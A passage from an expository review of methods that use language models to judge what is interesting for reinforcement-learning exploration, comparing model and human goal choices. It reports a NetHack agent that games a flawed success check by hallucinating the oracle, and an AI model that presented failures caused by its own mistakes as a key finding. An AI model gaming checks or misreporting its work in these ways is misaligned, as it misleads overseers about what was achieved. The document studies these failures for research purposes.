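$$r^{i}(m)=\begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^{3} & \text{if } r(m)\ge\epsilon,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode and $\epsilon$ is the median score. The second door that opens is worth an eighth as much as the first, and the third is worth 1/27. The cut-off at the median removes a lot of noise from uncertain judgements, but it also means that the agent gets no reward for half of what it might see.

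Dividing by $N(m)^3$ serves the same purpose as ELLM's once-per-episode rule. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player, but the agent had no command for using them.

### Better scores and more cautious play

An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained to maximise the score. An agent that received both rewards did better still. Klissarov and colleagues partly attribute this to the events Llama 2 preferred. Opening a door or finding a hidden passage earns no points immediately but often leads to something valuable. Motif rewards the agent as soon as it does these things, so the agent doesn't have to work out the connection from points it earns much later.

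The agent did well partly because the researchers wrote in the prompt that killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs were good. When they removed these hints, the agent still did well, but its score was clearly lower. Changing this part of the prompt is also an easy way to steer the agent. An agent trained with instructions to favour gold collected about twice as much gold as one trained without hints.

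The agent trained on the score alone rushed down into the dungeon, where it met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which is closer to how people play.

In NetHack, the player starts with a pet, such as a kitten or little dog. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to score from. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained only on Motif's reward, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. When the researchers prompted Llama 2 to favour combat, the resulting reward function ranked attacking the dog much higher.

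Other preferences had less to do with human taste. For example, Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, whatever they were about.

### Misalignment by composition

The hardest task in these experiments was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. An agent trained with both Motif's reward and the reward for completing the task succeeded about 30% of the time. But when the researchers watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

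It had found a way to cheat. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster. It killed and ate the mold, which made it see other monsters as random characters from the game. It then stopped fighting and stayed close to a monster, even if attacked. If it survived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the oracle. The success check relied on how characters looked, so it counted the task as completed.

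Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to unwanted behaviour when combined. An agent trained on the task reward alone never discovered the trick. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to survive and fight, and the task reward then reinforced using those skills to cheat.

The mistake was in the success check, not in Llama 2's preferences. When the researchers changed the check so that finding the oracle didn't count during a hallucination, Motif still succeeded, though less often. But the preferences affected whether the agent found the mistake. After the researchers reworded Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. This difference would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts.

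Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 stories of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. They argue that using models trained on internet data hasn't solved the problem of agents exploiting badly specified rewards, and can make it worse. A designer who adds a human-interest prior should therefore test the success check again, because a more capable explorer may find mistakes in it that a weaker one never reached.

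### Limiting the damage from wrong preferences

Motif simply adds its reward to the task reward, so a wrong preference can lead the agent away from the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a safer way of combining them. It treats the learned score as a potential $\Phi$, which works like height on a hill, and rewards the agent for the change in potential when it moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$:

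$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent gains reward by going to a promising place but loses it again by leaving, so it can't profit from going round in circles. In theory, mistakes in the potential may slow learning down but don't change which behaviour is best for the task.

This wouldn't have prevented the hallucination trick, because the task reward itself reinforced it. It also doesn't help an agent that has no task, since the rewards for moving up and down the hill cancel out and leave nothing to maximise.

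Another approach is to correct the judgements themselves. *GoalLadder* (2025) has a model compare the same situations repeatedly and keeps a running rating for each, like a chess player's, so a single wrong answer has little effect. The model judges progress on a task the designer describes rather than interest, but the technique could also make judgements of interest more reliable.

### Comparing pictures: SENSEI

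Few environments produce text messages the way NetHack does, so *SENSEI* adapts Motif to images by having GPT-4 choose the more interesting of two pictures. The pictures come from an agent that explored with Plan2Explore, which has no prior about what humans find interesting.

A second reward encourages the agent to try unfamiliar things. SENSEI trains several networks to predict what will happen next and measures how much their predictions differ, which is usually a sign that the agent has little experience of a situation. If $r^{\text{sem}}$ is the predicted interest and $r^{\text{dis}}$ is the disagreement between the networks, the reward is

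$$r=r^{\text{sem}}+\beta\, r^{\text{dis}},$$

where $\beta$ is small in ordinary situations and larger in the most interesting ones. The agent first goes to an interesting object, such as a key, and then experiments with it.

An experiment in MiniHack, which uses small custom levels based on NetHack, shows why the method needs both rewards. In one level, the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest. An agent that received only the interest reward often took the key to the chest but then stayed there without opening it, because standing there with the key earned the interest reward and opening the chest ended the episode. When the second reward was added, the agent had a reason to try opening the chest, and it collected much more of the level's own reward, which it never saw during training.

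SENSEI also worked with a simulated robot arm at a desk, where it interacted with most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND did. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, and RND mostly hit the buttons in the middle of the desk. SENSEI did about as well when GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk as when the researchers provided one. These results come from only three runs of each method.

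What the agent learned by exploring helped it later. On a MiniHack task with a key and a locked door, it needed about a hundredth as many steps as PPO, which took more than 20 million. Much of this advantage comes from SENSEI's world model, which PPO doesn't have, but the agent also learned faster than one that had explored using Plan2Explore with the same kind of world model.

The quality of the pictures limits SENSEI. The robot arm sometimes blocked the view, so the researchers had to add a second camera for GPT-4. SENSEI also partly reinforces the habits of the agent that collected the pictures. If that agent never opened the drawer, GPT-4 would have no picture of an open drawer to prefer. The researchers suggest collecting new pictures with the trained agent and repeating the process.

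### Choosing where to return: Intelligent Go-Explore

SENSEI's strategy of going to an interesting place before experimenting comes from Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that return to a saved situation, explore from there, and save any new situations they reach. This keeps the agent from losing track of promising places or getting distracted on the way back.

The original Go-Explore relied on rules that people wrote for each game. In one Atari game, it saved a situation if the agent had reached a new place or had more keys than before, and it favoured situations it had returned to less often. It then explored by acting at random. In Intelligent Go-Explore, a language model chooses which situation to return to, picks the actions, and decides whether each new situation is interesting enough to save. The method doesn't train an agent, because the model plays the game itself. It needs a way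 to return to a saved situation, which is easy in a simulator but not in a real house.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With GPT-4, it solved all 100 puzzles within 150 operations and was 70.8% faster on average than a standard systematic search. In a text-based maze with a hidden coin, it was the only method in the comparison that found the coin.

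The researchers also replaced the model's decisions one at a time. The table shows success rates for the Game of 24, for putting one object next to another in BabyAI, and for a text game about cooking.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model makes all the decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Returns to a random situation | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Saves every new situation | 93% | 64% | 64% |
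| Acts at random | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |

Random actions hurt results the most in every case. The model therefore helped most by choosing actions, rather than by judging which situations were interesting. Choosing where to return made a clear difference only in BabyAI. The other effects of choosing and filtering situations are less certain, because each result in BabyAI and the cooking game comes from 25 runs.

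Lu and colleagues hope that a language model will recognise lucky discoveries that no designer expected. This is plausible, since a rule that looks only for new places and more keys will miss everything else. But every game in these experiments had a stated goal, and the prompt asked for situations relevant to that goal or likely to lead to further stepping stones. The experiments therefore don't show whether the model would save a discovery whose value people wouldn't recognise.

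### From games to research and testing

The same combination of an archive, new proposals and a check for interest also works outside games. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) mentions The AI Scientist, which proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, and ADAS, which designs new AI agents. The paper's own system looks for things a language model can and can't do.

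One model, called the scientist, reads some earlier tasks and writes a new one for another model, the subject. The scientist compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject then attempts the task several times, and either a program or another model scores the answers. The system records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

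With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 1,330 of 5,000 proposals passed the filter, at a cost of about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less often on the hardest tasks.

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist and GPT-4o remained the subject, 2,873 tasks passed. Many were more unusual, such as designing a language for underwater creatures that navigate by echoes. The higher number may reflect less strict filtering rather than more ideas, because each scientist filtered its own proposals. But the difference in style shows that the results depend on which model decides what is interesting, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

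A filter for interest can also miss harmful failures in safety testing. A model that sometimes copies a number incorrectly into a form could do real harm, but a scientist that looks for interesting tasks might never test for this. The system is therefore better used to supplement ordinary tests than to replace them, as Lu and colleagues recommend.

In research, a surprising proposal is useful only if someone can test whether it works. Dharna and colleagues argue that AI systems can speed up discovery if their goals are well defined and people check the results carefully. Experiments can then filter out ideas that sounded interesting but were bad, though any good ideas the language model never proposed will still go untested.

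### How early the preference acts

The table compares the methods by when the language model's preference comes in and what can happen without its approval.

| Method | When the preference acts | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI-EPIC | Before the task exists, and again before training | An unexpected way of doing an approved task |
| DiCode | Before the practice world exists | Anything the agent learns in the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the training steps |
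| Automated Capability Discovery | Before the subject sees the task | A surprising answer to an approved task |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | At every choice of situation and action | A surprising result of an action the model chose, if the model then saves it |
| LMA3 | Partly before the episode, through proposed goals, and partly afterwards, through descriptions | An accident that the model would not have proposed but does describe |
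| Motif | After an event, through a reward learned in advance | Anything the task reward pays for, including mistakes in the success check |
| SENSEI | After the agent reaches a situation, through a reward learned in advance | Unfamiliar behaviour, especially near something interesting |

Applying the model's preference early saves the most time because the agent never practises tasks the model rates as pointless. It can also take the agent to places it wouldn't reach alone, such as a bridge that OMNI-EPIC wrote in code. Applying the preference late leaves more room for accidental discoveries, but the agent has to make them first, and in a large world it may never do so.

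Judging late also doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise an accident as valuable. LMA3's agents had achieved some of the researchers' 69 goals without ChatGPT mentioning it, and the researchers discovered this only because the agents had kept the commands. A designer who hopes for unexpected discoveries should store what the agent did as well as the model's descriptions of it, so that someone can search the records later with a different test.

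## Checking whose taste the model expresses

ELLM, OMNI and their successors use a language model's choices as a stand-in for people's. Their experiments mostly measure how much the agent learns, but an agent could learn a lot from a model whose preferences are unlike any person's. A more direct check is to give people and models the same free choice and compare the results. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* because OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and similar systems rely on the assumption that a model can stand in for people, but their experiments had not tested it this way.

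### Choosing which potion to learn

The comparison uses a game from an earlier psychology experiment. In the game, an apprentice alchemist can try to brew six potions. Each potion has one correct recipe, with two or four ingredients in a particular order. A blind guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right for a two-ingredient recipe and a 1 in 24 chance for a four-ingredient recipe. Some recipes use basic ingredients, such as mushrooms or a frog, and others use ready-made potions. Some recipes also share hidden parts, so solving one can help with another.

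The player first makes 12 practice attempts at potions that the game assigns. In each of the next 144 attempts, the player chooses a potion, tries a recipe, and sees whether the flask fills. The player then takes a surprise test, which includes each potion four times, along with two new ones whose recipes follow from the others. The 175 players got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so their choices largely reflect what they wanted to learn.

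Five models played a text version 50 times each, and before every choice they received a record of all their earlier attempts. Four were general-purpose, and the fifth, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments to behave like the participants.

One of the nine measures is entropy, which describes how evenly a player spread their choices. If $p_i$ is the share of choices that went to potion $i$, the entropy is

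$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i\ln p_i.$$

It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and $\ln 6\approx 1.79$ for one who picks all six equally often. The table gives averages for seven of the measures. The last row shows how often players worked through possible recipes in the order the game listed the ingredients.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
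|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while choosing freely | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct on the test, same potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct on the test, new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
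| Systematic recipe tests | 13.4 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

People's average entropy equals that of a player choosing evenly among about 5.3 potions. For GPT-5 and Claude, the figure is about 1.1 potions. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept repeating it, so it succeeded often and learned little. Its median test score was 17%, about what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen did much the same. Claude also kept to one potion but usually never found the recipe. Centaur switched potions more often than people did and learned few recipes.

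Gemini behaved most like people. It didn't differ significantly from them on four of the nine measures, including how often it repeated a potion and how often it went through all six in a regular cycle. But it learned nearly every recipe in nearly every run, which people did not.

Claude chose easy, two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did, but its pattern of choices was very different. People mixed easy and hard potions, while in most of its runs Claude chose almost only easy ones. Its favourite potion was the first on the list in all 50 runs, so the 62% probably reflects how often the list began with an easy potion.

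### Fifty runs are not fifty people

People differed a lot in how much they learned. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, compared with 3 to 12 for the models. During free choice, however, the success rates of GPT-5 and Qwen varied more between runs than people's did.

That variation doesn't show that the model has varied tastes. The game came in ten layouts, with potions and ingredients in different places. When Molinaro and colleagues turned off the random sampling in Qwen's answers, only the layout could make runs differ, yet Qwen's success rate still varied twice as much as people's. A designer who asks the same model 50 times therefore gets something closer to one judge's answers to 50 versions of a form than to the answers of 50 judges.

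Molinaro and colleagues also compared each run with the person who behaved most like it. For every model, the runs were further from their closest person than people were from each other, so the models didn't represent a particular kind of player either.

### What changing the prompt did

The researchers tried to change the models' behaviour in three ways. They had models reason step by step before answering, told them to act as a university student taking part in a study for course credit, and replaced the game's key words with invented ones, so that potions became "daxes" and ingredients "blickets". The table shows how often three models chose the same potion twice in a row. People did so 54% of the time.

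| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53% | 93% | 94% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 98% | 69% |
| Acting as a student | 33% | 95% | 94% |
| Invented words | 49% | 99% | 87% |

Reasoning made Qwen's choices more varied and doubled its test score to 38%, but it made GPT-5 even more repetitive. The student persona hardly affected GPT-5 or Qwen, but it made Gemini behave less like people. With the persona, Gemini went through all the potions in order about ten times on average, compared with twice for people. Using invented words or limiting how many earlier attempts the models could see made little difference.

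Reading a text version didn't cause the difference from people either. GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a web browser, played on a copy of the original website with the same instructions as the people. It kept choosing the same potions whether or not its recipes worked, and it differed from people on every measure except which screen position it preferred.

In a separate fishing game, players fill a net with one kind of animal and lose the contents if they switch to another. People tend to stay with their first choice too long. Gemini and Qwen did this about as much as people did, GPT-5 did it more, and Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs. Centaur switched too early. A model that matched people in this game would be copying a mistake, and Molinaro and colleagues note that a match isn't always desirable.

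These results are more worrying for a method like Intelligent Go-Explore, in which the language model decides at every step what to try next, than for OMNI. The game tests how a model divides its effort among goals. OMNI doesn't leave that division to the language model, because it measures the agent's learning progress. The potions differ in colour and length of recipe but have no use, so the game doesn't test whether a model knows that people would rather have a diamond than a handful of dirt. A model might also repeat one potion 140 times and still say that repeating a mastered task is boring for someone else.

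### What people and GPT-4o would do in a living room

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied more meaningful goals. They gave 176 people a list of objects in a living room and asked them to invent at least three tasks to pass the time, each with a goal and a way of keeping score. Some lists included another person, and some left out the most entertaining objects, such as dice and a basketball. They gave GPT-4o the same request, either with no further information or with the results of a participant's personality questionnaires.

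About a third of the tasks people invented involved relaxing or doing household activities, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's tasks without people's profiles and 5% with them. With profiles, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic, such as playing music or writing. When the room contained another person, 58% of people's tasks included that person, in activities from guessing games to pillow fights, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's tasks without profiles and 24% with them. People who valued openness to change invented more novel tasks, but giving GPT-4o their profiles didn't reproduce this pattern.

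Another 75 people then rated tasks without knowing where they came from, and found GPT-4o's more novel and slightly more fun than people's. The comparison may favour GPT-4o because it covered only the first task GPT-4o wrote for each profile but all the tasks people wrote, including any they added just to reach three. Even so, it distinguishes what people find interesting from what they choose to do, both of which "human interest" can mean. People may rate an activity as interesting without choosing to do it, and may choose to rest or tidy up without finding it interesting.

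Lu, Song and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings widens this gap, because raters reward answers that seem engaging, and a suggestion to clean the room doesn't seem engaging. This bias may be welcome in an agent that invents games. But a household robot that practised GPT-4o's suggestions would spend little time on housework, even though its designer added the prior to make it useful.

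### Finding things that lead to other things

Good exploration also depends on recognising which discoveries will lead to others. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, studied this in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) work, so guessing soon stops being useful.

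| Player | Average number of elements found within 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The human average comes from 29,493 players, who made about 159 attempts each on average, and 90% of them stopped before 500. The models always had 500 attempts, so most models did worse than people despite having far more chances. The extra attempts also exaggerate o1's lead in the table, though they are unlikely to explain a gap this large on their own. The game's recipes are also easy to find online, and o1 may have memorized some.

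Pan and colleagues compared two reasons for choosing an element. One is uncertainty, or how little the player has used the element. The other is empowerment, which here means how many new elements it could lead to. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one, so a player who cares about empowerment will experiment with "human" first. People's choices reflected both reasons. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their answers more random, increased their use of unfamiliar elements but not of empowering ones.

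The researchers also examined the larger Llama model's internal layers, which process text in sequence. The signals most closely related to the model's choices and to uncertainty appeared in the first two layers, while the signal for empowerment appeared only in layer 72. They conclude that the model makes its choice before it has processed what an element could lead to. This is consistent with the better result of o1, which reasons at length before answering, but they couldn't examine o1 in the same way.

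Later models don't always explore well, even with reasoning. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave GPT-5 and other models three search problems with a limited number of queries. In one, the model looks for the highest reward in a tree where some branches look good at first but hardly improve, while others start low and rise steadily. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58% of the highest possible reward on average, compared with 94% for a few lines of code that mostly follow promising branches but sometimes pick others at random. With the same number of queries, a smaller version of GPT-5 did worse with reasoning than without it on all three problems.

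This experiment compares models with programs rather than people, and its trees have no names that common sense could interpret. It still suggests that o1's success in a game full of familiar objects may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. A model that explores better also isn't necessarily one that behaves more like people. o1's results were further from people's than those of any other model in the table, but a designer who only wants discoveries would still choose it.

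### Models judging ideas, including their own

Much newer models still have trouble with work that calls for judgement. The research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that involve judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent guided by this judgement could spend a long time investigating results caused by its own mistakes.

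A model that judges its own work may also favour it. This bias matters most when the same model proposes tasks and decides which are interesting, as in Automated Capability Discovery. Using a more capable model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

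### How much of the taste comes from the prompt

The person who writes the prompt can also easily pass on their own taste through examples. Six of the ten sensible actions that earned ELLM's agent a reward in Crafter already appeared in the prompt's worked examples, so the experiment can't show whether Codex suggested those six from common sense or copied them. Codex must have supplied the other four from what it knew about such games.

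The problem is greater in OMNI. The examples in its prompt already labelled repeats of mastered tasks as boring, and all 90 boring tasks in the Crafter experiment were repeats. GPT-3 could therefore sort the list by continuing the pattern in the prompt. This saves the designer from labelling every task, but the preference came from Zhang and colleagues. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 would have found these repeats boring without being told.

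Two of the methods in the previous section also depend heavily on wording. New examples changed which goals ChatGPT identified in LMA3, and Motif's agent earned a lower score when the prompt no longer included a description of what was good in NetHack. But telling GPT-5 to act like a student, or giving GPT-4o a person's questionnaire results, had very little effect. These experiments used different models and tasks, but they suggest that a designer who wants a particular group's taste should show the model choices the group has made rather than describe the group.

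A designer can measure how much the examples influence the model's answers by reversing the examples' labels, so that repeats are marked as interesting and new tasks as boring. If the model's answers reverse too, the examples determine them. If the model still rates new tasks as more interesting, that preference comes from the model itself and may or may not match people's.

### Measures that already contain the answer

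An evaluation is circular if the same taste guides the system and grades it. In OMNI's Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting, wrote the examples, and built the oracle, so the oracle is free of error only by their definition. If OMNI performs almost as well as the oracle, GPT-3 has reproduced the researchers' labels. The result would be the same even if most people disagreed with those labels.

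OMNI-EPIC has a similar problem. It measures progress by counting the tasks that the robot has learned and that a language model judges interesting, but the tasks were also generated using a language model's sense of what is interesting. A model with an odd preference for bridges could propose many bridge tasks, judge them interesting, and produce a high progress score.

The 50 participants in OMNI-EPIC's human study judged only whether the robot had completed its task, not whether the task was interesting, so the study doesn't solve this problem. The map of tasks that Faldor and colleagues used to measure variety is less circular because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment, but it measures how much the tasks differ, not how interesting they are.

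Two experiments described earlier come closer to an independent test. In Housekeep, the correct places for objects came from a survey, so Du and colleagues could count how often the language model disagreed with people. The 69 hidden goals in the test of LMA3 still reflect the researchers' taste, but the system couldn't influence them.

### A test protocol

A designer can run the following test before training an agent. It needs a few dozen people and a list of tasks from the environment the agent will explore.

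1. Decide whose taste matters and which question to ask them. "Which would you do?", "Which is more interesting?" and "Which is more useful to learn?" can have different answers. The participants should resemble the people who will use the results. The students in the potion game and the raters aged 18 to 31 in the living-room study may not be a good guide to what an older person wants from a household robot.
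2. Collect people's answers first. About 200 pairs of tasks, each judged by at least five people, is a reasonable start. The people who write the prompt shouldn't be among them, and none of the pairs should appear in the prompt.
3. Ask the model the same question about the same pairs. Show each pair in both orders, because a model may simply prefer whatever comes first, as Claude did with the potions.
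4. Compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Suppose two people choose the same task in 80% of pairs, and the model agrees with a person in 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model achieves $(70-50)/(80-50)$, or about two-thirds, of the agreement that is realistic to expect. With 200 pairs, the 70% is accurate to within about six percentage points.
5. Look at the spread as well as the average. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair and the model picks the same side every time, it removes the minority's preference. Repeating the question won't bring that preference back.
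6. Change the prompt and repeat step 3. Try it without examples, with the labels reversed, with different wording, with invented names, and with a model from another company. Whatever changes with the examples comes from the person who wrote them.
7. Let the model make a long series of choices, with the results of earlier ones in view, and compare it with people doing the same. A model that judges pairs sensibly may still settle on one goal and stay there.
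8. After a short training run, have people rate a sample of the tasks the agent practised, mixed with tasks that people invented and others drawn at random, without saying which is which. The model that chose the tasks shouldn't be the one that grades them.

The steps that use only the model take little effort, and a designer should repeat them whenever the model or the prompt changes. The designer can reuse people's answers as long as the tasks and the intended users stay the same. If the model fails step 4 but the agent learns well, the designer may keep the model but should describe it as a useful guide to exploration, not as a measure of what people find interesting.

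## Finding what the prior rules out

A language model that judges what is interesting exactly as people do can still keep an agent from something valuable, because people overlook valuable things. So a designer also has to find out which goals the agent will no longer reach. The answer depends on whether the method rules a goal out or only makes it rare, and on which other goals depend on that goal.

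### What a small probability is worth

OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Suppose the agent in Zhang and colleagues' Crafter experiment is making equal learning progress on all 15 interesting tasks and all 90 boring ones, and the impossible tasks get no weight. The chance of drawing a particular boring task is then

$$\frac{0.001}{15\times 1+90\times 0.001}=\frac{0.001}{15.09}\approx\frac{1}{15{,}000}.$$

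Without the language model, the chance of drawing a particular boring task would be 1 in 105. Training lasted 100 million steps, or about 67,000 episodes of the maximum 1,500 steps. In 67,000 draws, that task would come up about four times with the language model and about 635 times without it.

Four attempts are not much to learn from, but OMNI also tests the agent on every task in every round, so the designer can see which skills are missing. The factor of 0.001 stays the same whatever happens in training. OMNI applies it after the curve that limits each task's weight, so even rapid improvement can't raise a boring task above a thousandth of the maximum weight. If the list contained 15,000 boring tasks, however, together they would take up half of the practice.

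In ELLM, the agent normally gets no reward for achieving a goal that the language model doesn't suggest, and it is unlikely to achieve one by accident. In Crafter, the agent has 260 actions and, late in training, acts at random 1% of the time, so it randomly picks a particular action about once in 26,000 steps. To make a tool, it must also be next to a table with the right materials at that moment. Even if it succeeds, it gets no reward that would lead it to do the same thing again.

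OMNI also rules out goals, but the designer does this when writing the list. Zhang and colleagues removed the need to survive from their main version of Crafter and kept only 15 of the game's 22 achievements. Planting a sapling was not on the list, so the language model's judgements could not have restored it.

Making the boring tasks rare did no overall harm in this experiment. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. By that measure, OMNI's agents learned 82 tasks, 14 of them interesting, while agents guided by learning progress alone learned 55, nine of them interesting. So OMNI's agents learned about 68 boring tasks, while the other agents learned about 46 despite practising them far more. OMNI's agents must have picked up most of these skills from related tasks.

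### A missing link

Codex, the language model in ELLM's Crafter experiment, never suggested making a wood pickaxe. That tool and the ten achievements that depend on it make up half of Crafter's 22 achievements. The agent needs the wood pickaxe to collect stone and coal. With stone it can place a stone, build a furnace, and make a stone sword or a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe lets it collect iron, which it needs to make an iron sword and an iron pickaxe, and only the iron pickaxe can collect a diamond.

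The table gives the same count, taken from the game's rules, for other achievements that a language model might leave out.

| Achievement left out | Other achievements that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Collect wood | 13 |
| Place table | 12 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 10 |
| Collect stone | 8 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 4 |
| Collect coal, collect iron or place furnace | 3 each |
| Collect sapling | 2 |
| Make wood sword, drink water or defeat zombie | 0 |

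If a model suggests 21 of the 22 achievements, or 95%, the agent may miss only the omitted achievement or more than half of them, depending on which one is omitted. Omissions are especially likely to break long chains. Collecting a diamond, for example, is the last of ten required achievements. If a model had an independent 95% chance of suggesting each one, it would suggest all ten only about 60% of the time. At 90%, this falls to about 35%.

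A reward for a later goal can sometimes make up for the lack of a reward for an earlier one. If an agent happens to make a pickaxe and then earns a reward for collecting stone, it can learn that the pickaxe was worth making. But ELLM's test for success in Crafter was lenient, and Du and colleagues report that agents sometimes earned the reward for mining stone without a pickaxe. An agent that can earn the reward this way has no reason to make one.

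The missing pickaxe doesn't explain all of ELLM's shortcomings. Eleven achievements are possible without it, but the agents unlocked only about six per episode. The pickaxe mattered more when Du and colleagues gave agents the later task of mining stone. Every pretraining method failed when agents were rewarded only for the final result, so the researchers rewarded each step along the way. This worked around the problem, but only because they already knew the steps.

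The share of good suggestions is a poor guide to what an agent will learn. When Du and colleagues cut the number of example goals in the prompt from seven to two, the share of good suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, but the agents did about as well in pretraining. A designer therefore has to check which goals are missing as well as how many suggestions are good.

### Results that have no description

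ELLM calculates its reward from captions, so it can't distinguish two results with the same caption. One of the later tasks in Crafter was to plant two saplings in a row. The captions don't include positions, so they are the same whether the second sapling is next to the first or ten cells away. The agent also gets no reward for the second sapling, because it has already achieved "place plant" in that episode. Du and colleagues point out that even a highly skilled ELLM agent couldn't have learned this task in pretraining. Some ELLM agents did learn it later, when they were rewarded for the task itself.

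The order of actions can get lost in the same way. Another later task was to collect water and then chop grass. ELLM's captions describe one action at a time, so the agent may have learned both skills without ever earning a reward for doing one after the other.

A method can generate endless goals and still leave out whole categories of them. In OMNI's kitchen, GPT-4 describes each task as a series of situations for the agent to bring about. It can specify 11 properties of an object, such as whether it is open, sliced, dirty or hot, and which objects it contains. These properties allow an unlimited number of tasks. Agents learned 13 of the tasks GPT-4 proposed, compared with two when the system generated tasks at random and selected them by learning progress. But none of the properties describes distance or direction, so although the agent can learn to put three cups in a cabinet, GPT-4 can't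 set it the task of lining them up with their handles facing the same way.

Fine manipulation poses a slightly different problem. Few people could describe the finger movements for picking up an egg, but the result is easy to describe, and the kitchen simulator records whether an egg is broken. An agent can learn movements that nobody can describe if it sometimes succeeds by trial and error and the system can recognise success. This is how ELLM's robot learned to step and turn in Housekeep. An agent can't learn a skill this way if the result can't be described, or if success is so rare that the agent needs guidance about the movements themselves.

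### Practice that only the agent needs

A task can also be boring for a person but useful for a program. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they added five synonyms for each verb in the Crafter tasks, so that "collect wood" also appeared as, for example, "gather wood" and "harvest wood". This turned the 15 interesting tasks into 90 and the 90 repeats into 540.

GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, which makes sense for anyone who knows English. But the agent started without any knowledge of language, so it had to learn from practice that "collect" and "gather" meant the same thing. After the researchers explained this in the prompt, GPT-3 marked the synonyms as interesting. The table shows the results after 30 million steps. The oracle uses hand-made labels, which also treated synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting.

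| Method | Tasks learned, of 630 | Interesting tasks learned, of 90 | Average success rate on all 630 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress alone | 302 | 53 | 32% |
| OMNI | 307 | 66 | 31% |
| Oracle | 389 | 66 | 42% |
| OMNI, told that the agent knows no language | 393 | 66 | 43% |

With the original prompt, OMNI learned barely more tasks in total than learning progress alone. The oracle's agents learned more tasks than OMNI's, but the extra tasks were all repeats such as "gather seven wood". The oracle also marked these as boring, so its agents probably learned them by practising "gather wood", which OMNI's agents rarely got to do. OMNI's agents learned as many of the interesting tasks as the oracle's, but less reliably, with an average success rate of 56% compared with 62%.

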